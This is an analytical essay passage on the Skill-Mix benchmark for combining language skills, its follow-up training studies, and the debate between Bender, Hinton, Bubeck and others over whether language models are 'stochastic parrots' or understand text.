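Further training could also raise a model's score without making it larger. For the conference version, Yu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B further on 878 good answers by GPT-4, each combining two skills. The share of its two-skill answers that earned full marks rose from 5 to 31 percent, slightly above that of the model ten times its size, but it became somewhat worse at chatting. The researchers treated this as a warning that developers could train models specifically to do well on the test.

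In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), again including Arora and Goyal, asked whether such training teaches anything more general. They divided the 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical ones and 48 others, mostly about reasoning, common sense and other people's minds. They trained two small models, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, on about 14,000 GPT-4 texts with one, two or three skills. Each of the 48 held-out skills appeared in these texts only on its own.

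The models still got better at combining the held-out skills. With three skills, LLaMA-2-13B improved from 4 to 37 percent and Mistral-7B from 8 to 49 percent. Mistral-7B also improved from 1 to 26 percent with four skills and from 1 to 13 percent with five, though none of its new training texts contained that many skills. LLaMA-2-13B reached only 9 percent with four skills and 2 percent with five.

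A control experiment helps to explain the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B only on texts with single skills, its score on single held-out skills rose from 46 to 87 percent, but its score on combinations of three rose only from 4 to 5 percent, so knowing the skills was not enough to combine them. Training on texts that combine skills seems to have taught the model something that carried over to other skills, which the researchers call a "meta-skill". They admit that all of these skills are fairly closely related.

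GPT-4 had written the training texts and graded the results, so the models might just have learned to write in a way that GPT-4 scores highly. To check, the researchers had another company's model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the answers again. On three skills from the full list, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from 7 to 57 percent under Claude's grading and from 2 to 33 percent under GPT-4's. Both sets of grades show a large improvement, though they differ considerably on the model's final score.

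These results complicate the theory, which derives the ability to combine skills from a fall in loss as models and data grow. Here, models of fixed size acquired much of that ability from a few thousand examples. The theory also covers only skills that the model has seen combined with others, and only combinations no larger than those in its training texts. Zhao and colleagues say their findings lie outside it. A high Skill-Mix score therefore doesn't show whether scale or suitable training data produced it, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on.

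They also applied the novelty calculation to their own models. They estimate that 11 percent of five-skill combinations appear in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, so a higher score would imply that a model had produced some new ones. After extra training on about 1,000 texts with four skills, LLaMA-2-13B scored 16 percent and Mistral-7B 23 percent on the literary and rhetorical skills. On the full list of skills, both scored only 6 percent. By this measure, even small models can produce new combinations, but only of the kinds of skill they were trained to combine.

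*Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on two Skill-Mix skills it was bad at, modus ponens and statistical syllogism. The researchers trained a separate new token for each skill. When they put both tokens in one prompt, the model usually displayed both skills in the same text, even though the tokens had not been trained together.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) applied the same approach to operations on digits and found many failures. The researchers first checked that each model had learned the individual skills. They then compared its accuracy when asked for two skills in a single call with its accuracy when asked for them in two separate calls. For 27 pairs of skills, the single call was at least 10 percentage points less accurate in three of the four models, including one with 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, this was true for 26 of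 the 27 pairs. Arora and Goyal's theory does not account for such incompatible pairs, because it treats all skills as interchangeable draws from one pool.

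## Does combining skills in new ways show understanding?

The three outside experts who commented on the work for Quanta Magazine praised different things. Hinton called the work "the most rigorous method I have seen" for showing that GPT-4 goes well beyond parroting, citing the model's new combinations of skills. He didn't say in the article that GPT-4 understands its own words. But he already regarded predicting words from learned features as a kind of understanding, so his main remaining doubt was probably whether GPT-4 was just copying.

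Bubeck argues that if a model can really perform tasks by combining any four skills out of a thousand, its training data can't have included every combination, so the model "must be doing generalization". He calls this compositional generalization "the essence of creativity". The inference to generalization is sound as long as the combinations really are new, but the claim about creativity is an opinion. Bubeck also credits the researchers with proving compositional generalization, which is generous, because they assumed from the start that skills mix at random. He told Ananthaswamy that the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means".

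Bahri, who works on the foundations of AI at Google DeepMind, called the automated grading "very simple and elegant", but the article doesn't quote her on understanding.

Arora distinguished originality from accuracy. If nobody has ever written a text like the one the model must produce, he said, the model "has to hallucinate". The duelling boast is an example, since no such duellist exists. The grader gives no points for truth, so an entirely false text can still get full marks.

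Bender declined to comment, and Ananthaswamy quotes no critic. He quotes Hinton, a colleague of Goyal's at Google DeepMind, and a Microsoft researcher who later moved to OpenAI. Readers who wanted the opposing view would have had to go back to work from 2020.

### The octopus on the cable

That year, Bender was tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. In *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, an oral history from Quanta Magazine (2025), she recalls that the computational linguist Alexander Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version of the argument to end the dispute, but she says it didn't.

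Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, specifically a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in a world that speaker and listener share. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts or a purely hypothetical world. A system trained only on form is trained on e without i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between them.

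They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. (Bender's first version had a dolphin. Koller preferred an octopus because its surroundings are less like ours.)

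The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing to offer, and A would discover the impostor if she survived. Bender and Koller say that A had supplied all the meaning she found in the replies.

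The story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules from a library of books. But Searle supposed that the answers would be perfect, while Bender and Koller's argument is partly a prediction that the answers of a system trained only on form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding.

Bender and Koller's forecast has done badly. They put the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Today's chatbots can do both. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, says in the oral history that he tried twice to expose GPT-3 as "a party trick" with logic questions, then had to admit to his group that it was much more than that. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that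 the internet has plenty of text about bears and sums, so patterns are enough. That may be right, but a defender who says so gives up the claim that the missing meaning will show in the replies.

Strictly speaking, the octopus argument also doesn't cover the models tested on Skill-Mix, so GPT-4's success there can't refute it. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict strings of text, but Yu and colleagues tested only models that had been trained further to follow instructions.

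*Climbing towards NLU* won a prize at its conference and provoked what another researcher in the oral history calls the "understanding wars". Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, responded with *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post as long as a paper. He describes it as a takedown, though he had Bender read a draft and correct some of his misunderstandings.

### Two definitions of more than a parrot

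Yu and colleagues consider a model more than a parrot if it correctly uses combinations of skills it hasn't seen before, whereas Bender and colleagues define a parrot by the absence of meaning. A model can therefore pass Yu and colleagues' test and still be a parrot by Bender and colleagues' definition.

Whether someone is copying is a separate question from whether they understand. Somebody who recites a proverb may understand it. A simple program that fills a sentence pattern with random words will soon write a sentence nobody has written before, yet it understands nothing. Bender and Koller allowed for new sentences without understanding in 2020, when they wrote that the octopus could probably produce new sentences of the kind B used to send.

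In October 2024, nine months after the article appeared, the education researcher Eamon Costello suggested to Bender that the parrot might be creating something new all the time (Bender, Costello and colleagues 2025, in *Unsafe AI for Education*). Bender answered that this is what "stochastic" means. The output is random but follows a probability distribution, "so it's parroting things back, but not verbatim". On that reading, GPT-4's new combinations are what a stochastic parrot would produce. She added that the metaphor is better drawn from the verb "to parrot" than from the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

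So the novelty calculation doesn't refute Bender's claim, but the word "correctly" in Yu and colleagues' definition is harder for her to dismiss. A program that filled sentence patterns at random would almost never get full marks. A text with six skills has to meet nine conditions at once, and GPT-4's best attempt met all nine in 29 percent of tasks under the basic scoring rule. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". GPT-4's Skill-Mix scores are evidence against this if she means luck in the ordinary sense, but they have no bearing on it if she means that nothing in the process is directed at truth.

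Just before it introduces the parrot, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also denies that a language model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio, who broadly agrees with the paper, finds the last denial the hardest to accept, because companies use human ratings to tune their models towards an imagined reader. He readily accepts the denial of intent: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Skill-Mix can't show that a model has intent either, since GPT-4 wrote its boast only because a prompt requested one.

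### Is correct use enough?

Supporters can reasonably reply that understanding consists in using skills flexibly and correctly. We judge other people that way. A teacher decides that a pupil understands metaphor when the pupil can invent new metaphors, find them in an unfamiliar poem and explain why a bad one fails. The teacher doesn't look inside the pupil's head for a relation between expressions and intents. If this test is enough for pupils, it is not obvious why a machine should have to meet a further requirement.

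Even if we accept this, Skill-Mix covers only a small part of what the teacher would look for. The prompt names each skill, defines it and gives an example, and the model writes a text using the skills as instructed. It doesn't have to notice self-serving bias in an unlabelled email, or withdraw a syllogism when somebody disputes the premise. Skill-Mix also doesn't test reading, which is the subject of the theory.

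A low score is also poor evidence that a model lacks understanding, since many people who understand every word of the instructions would fail a task that requires six skills. High scores can mislead too. When Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-13B on texts from GPT-4, its score on three held-out skills rose about ninefold. Few people would take this as a ninefold gain in how well the model understood language. It had probably learned how to do this kind of writing task.

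Flexibility also has to extend beyond one kind of task. In the oral history, the computer scientist Yejin Choi describes a paper from late 2023, just before the article appeared, in which the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but suddenly did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers. Long multiplication is a combination of simple skills, so models of that generation could combine rhetorical devices in new ways but failed to combine steps of arithmetic. Later models do far better. But a supporter who defines understanding as flexible use has to count the failures as well as the successes, and GPT-4's record is mixed.

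If no performance could count as evidence of understanding, then the critics' claim that language models don't understand is true by definition, and no experiment is relevant to it. Bender and Koller come close to this position when they say that form alone cannot "in principle" lead to meaning. Yet they also expected the octopus in their thought experiment to be caught, and people could only catch it by its performance.

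### The dispute after the article

Few sceptics have replied directly to the article or the theory. Specialists who took up the mathematics, such as Nayak and Varshney, wanted to improve the account of how skills emerge, not to argue about meaning. *Media*, Bender's online list of her op-eds and interviews, includes no op-ed about the theory, and her 2024 slides don't mention it. Her later statements are about language models in general and should not be presented as her answer to Arora and Goyal.

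The nearest thing to a direct confrontation was a debate between Bender and Bubeck in California on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they debated whether language models really understand or only mimic their training data. "Sparks" comes from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper with Bubeck as lead author. Neither the theory nor Skill-Mix appears in the museum's account.

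Bender argued that human understanding draws on context and on cues from the speaker, while a model is trained only on the form of words. She said the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, from data that isn't secret. Her demand for open data is a fair objection to Skill-Mix, which had to use a public corpus in place of GPT-4's secret one. But asking for evidence also suggests that she thinks some evidence could count, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that form can never be enough.

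Bubeck said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". He didn't think benchmarks could show it, and said the only way to judge was to interact with a system and probe how deep it could go. By that standard, Skill-Mix can't prove understanding, because it is a benchmark. He also suggested asking whether a chatbot had helped you understand something, instead of whether the chatbot had understood it. By the end he was calling the models both parrot and spark, and describing understanding as a continuum. In the 2024 article he had said that they "cannot be just mimicking" their training data. The two statements are compatible, but the later one allows for much more mimicry.

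Bender told IEEE Spectrum, as she had told Costello, that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was never meant as an insult. IEEE Spectrum published the interview, "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'", on 30 June 2026.

People now use "stochastic parrot" to make several different claims. Some mean that a model only keeps track of which words tend to follow which, and GPT-4's texts with six skills are strong evidence against that. Others mean that a model's competence is shallow and will fail on anything unfamiliar. New combinations of familiar skills are some evidence against this too, though Choi's multiplication results support it. Still others mean that nobody is accountable for the words, or that the system has no purposes or inner life, and a writing test can't settle any of these. Sceptics who lose the argument over the first claim can keep using the phrase by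 switching to another meaning, perhaps without noticing. Their opponents make a similar mistake when they refute one claim and conclude that they have refuted them all.

### Quanta's return to the question

John Pavlus's oral history, based on interviews with 19 researchers, gives both camps the space that the 2024 article did not. It includes Bender and people who thought she was wrong. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India agreed with some of Bender's points but disliked how the whole field "organized themselves for and against the paper". Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that anyone studying a system's abilities should use systems whose training data they can inspect, though most of the field doesn't. The novelty calculation would have been much stronger if GPT-4's training data had been available to inspect.

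In the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, declines to take a side on whether language models understand. She sees "understanding" as shorthand for a collection of things, one of which may just be being human, rather than a single thing that a system has or lacks. She thinks this is why people say things like "they know, but they don't really know". She expects scientists to split the word into smaller concepts that they can define precisely. In her view, whether models have enough of what those concepts describe depends on why we want to know. They may for many practical purposes, but probably not for the deeper question that people often have in mind. She also isn't persuaded by the objection that a model is "just math", because anyone who studies the mind scientifically expects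 to find some kind of model there too.

Pavlick's approach makes it easier to say what is wrong with the headline "New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text". In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model understands a text if it does well on multiple-choice questions about it. Schools test reading in much the same way, so this is a reasonable use of the word. But the theory assumes that better prediction is linked to better answers, so in this sense the headline presents an assumption as a finding. Neither paper tries to show that chatbots understand in the fuller sense that Bender and Hinton were arguing about. The subheading's "Far from being 'stochastic parrots'" is fair if a parrot is a machine that copies, but it doesn't address the 2021 paper's definition, which was about meaning.
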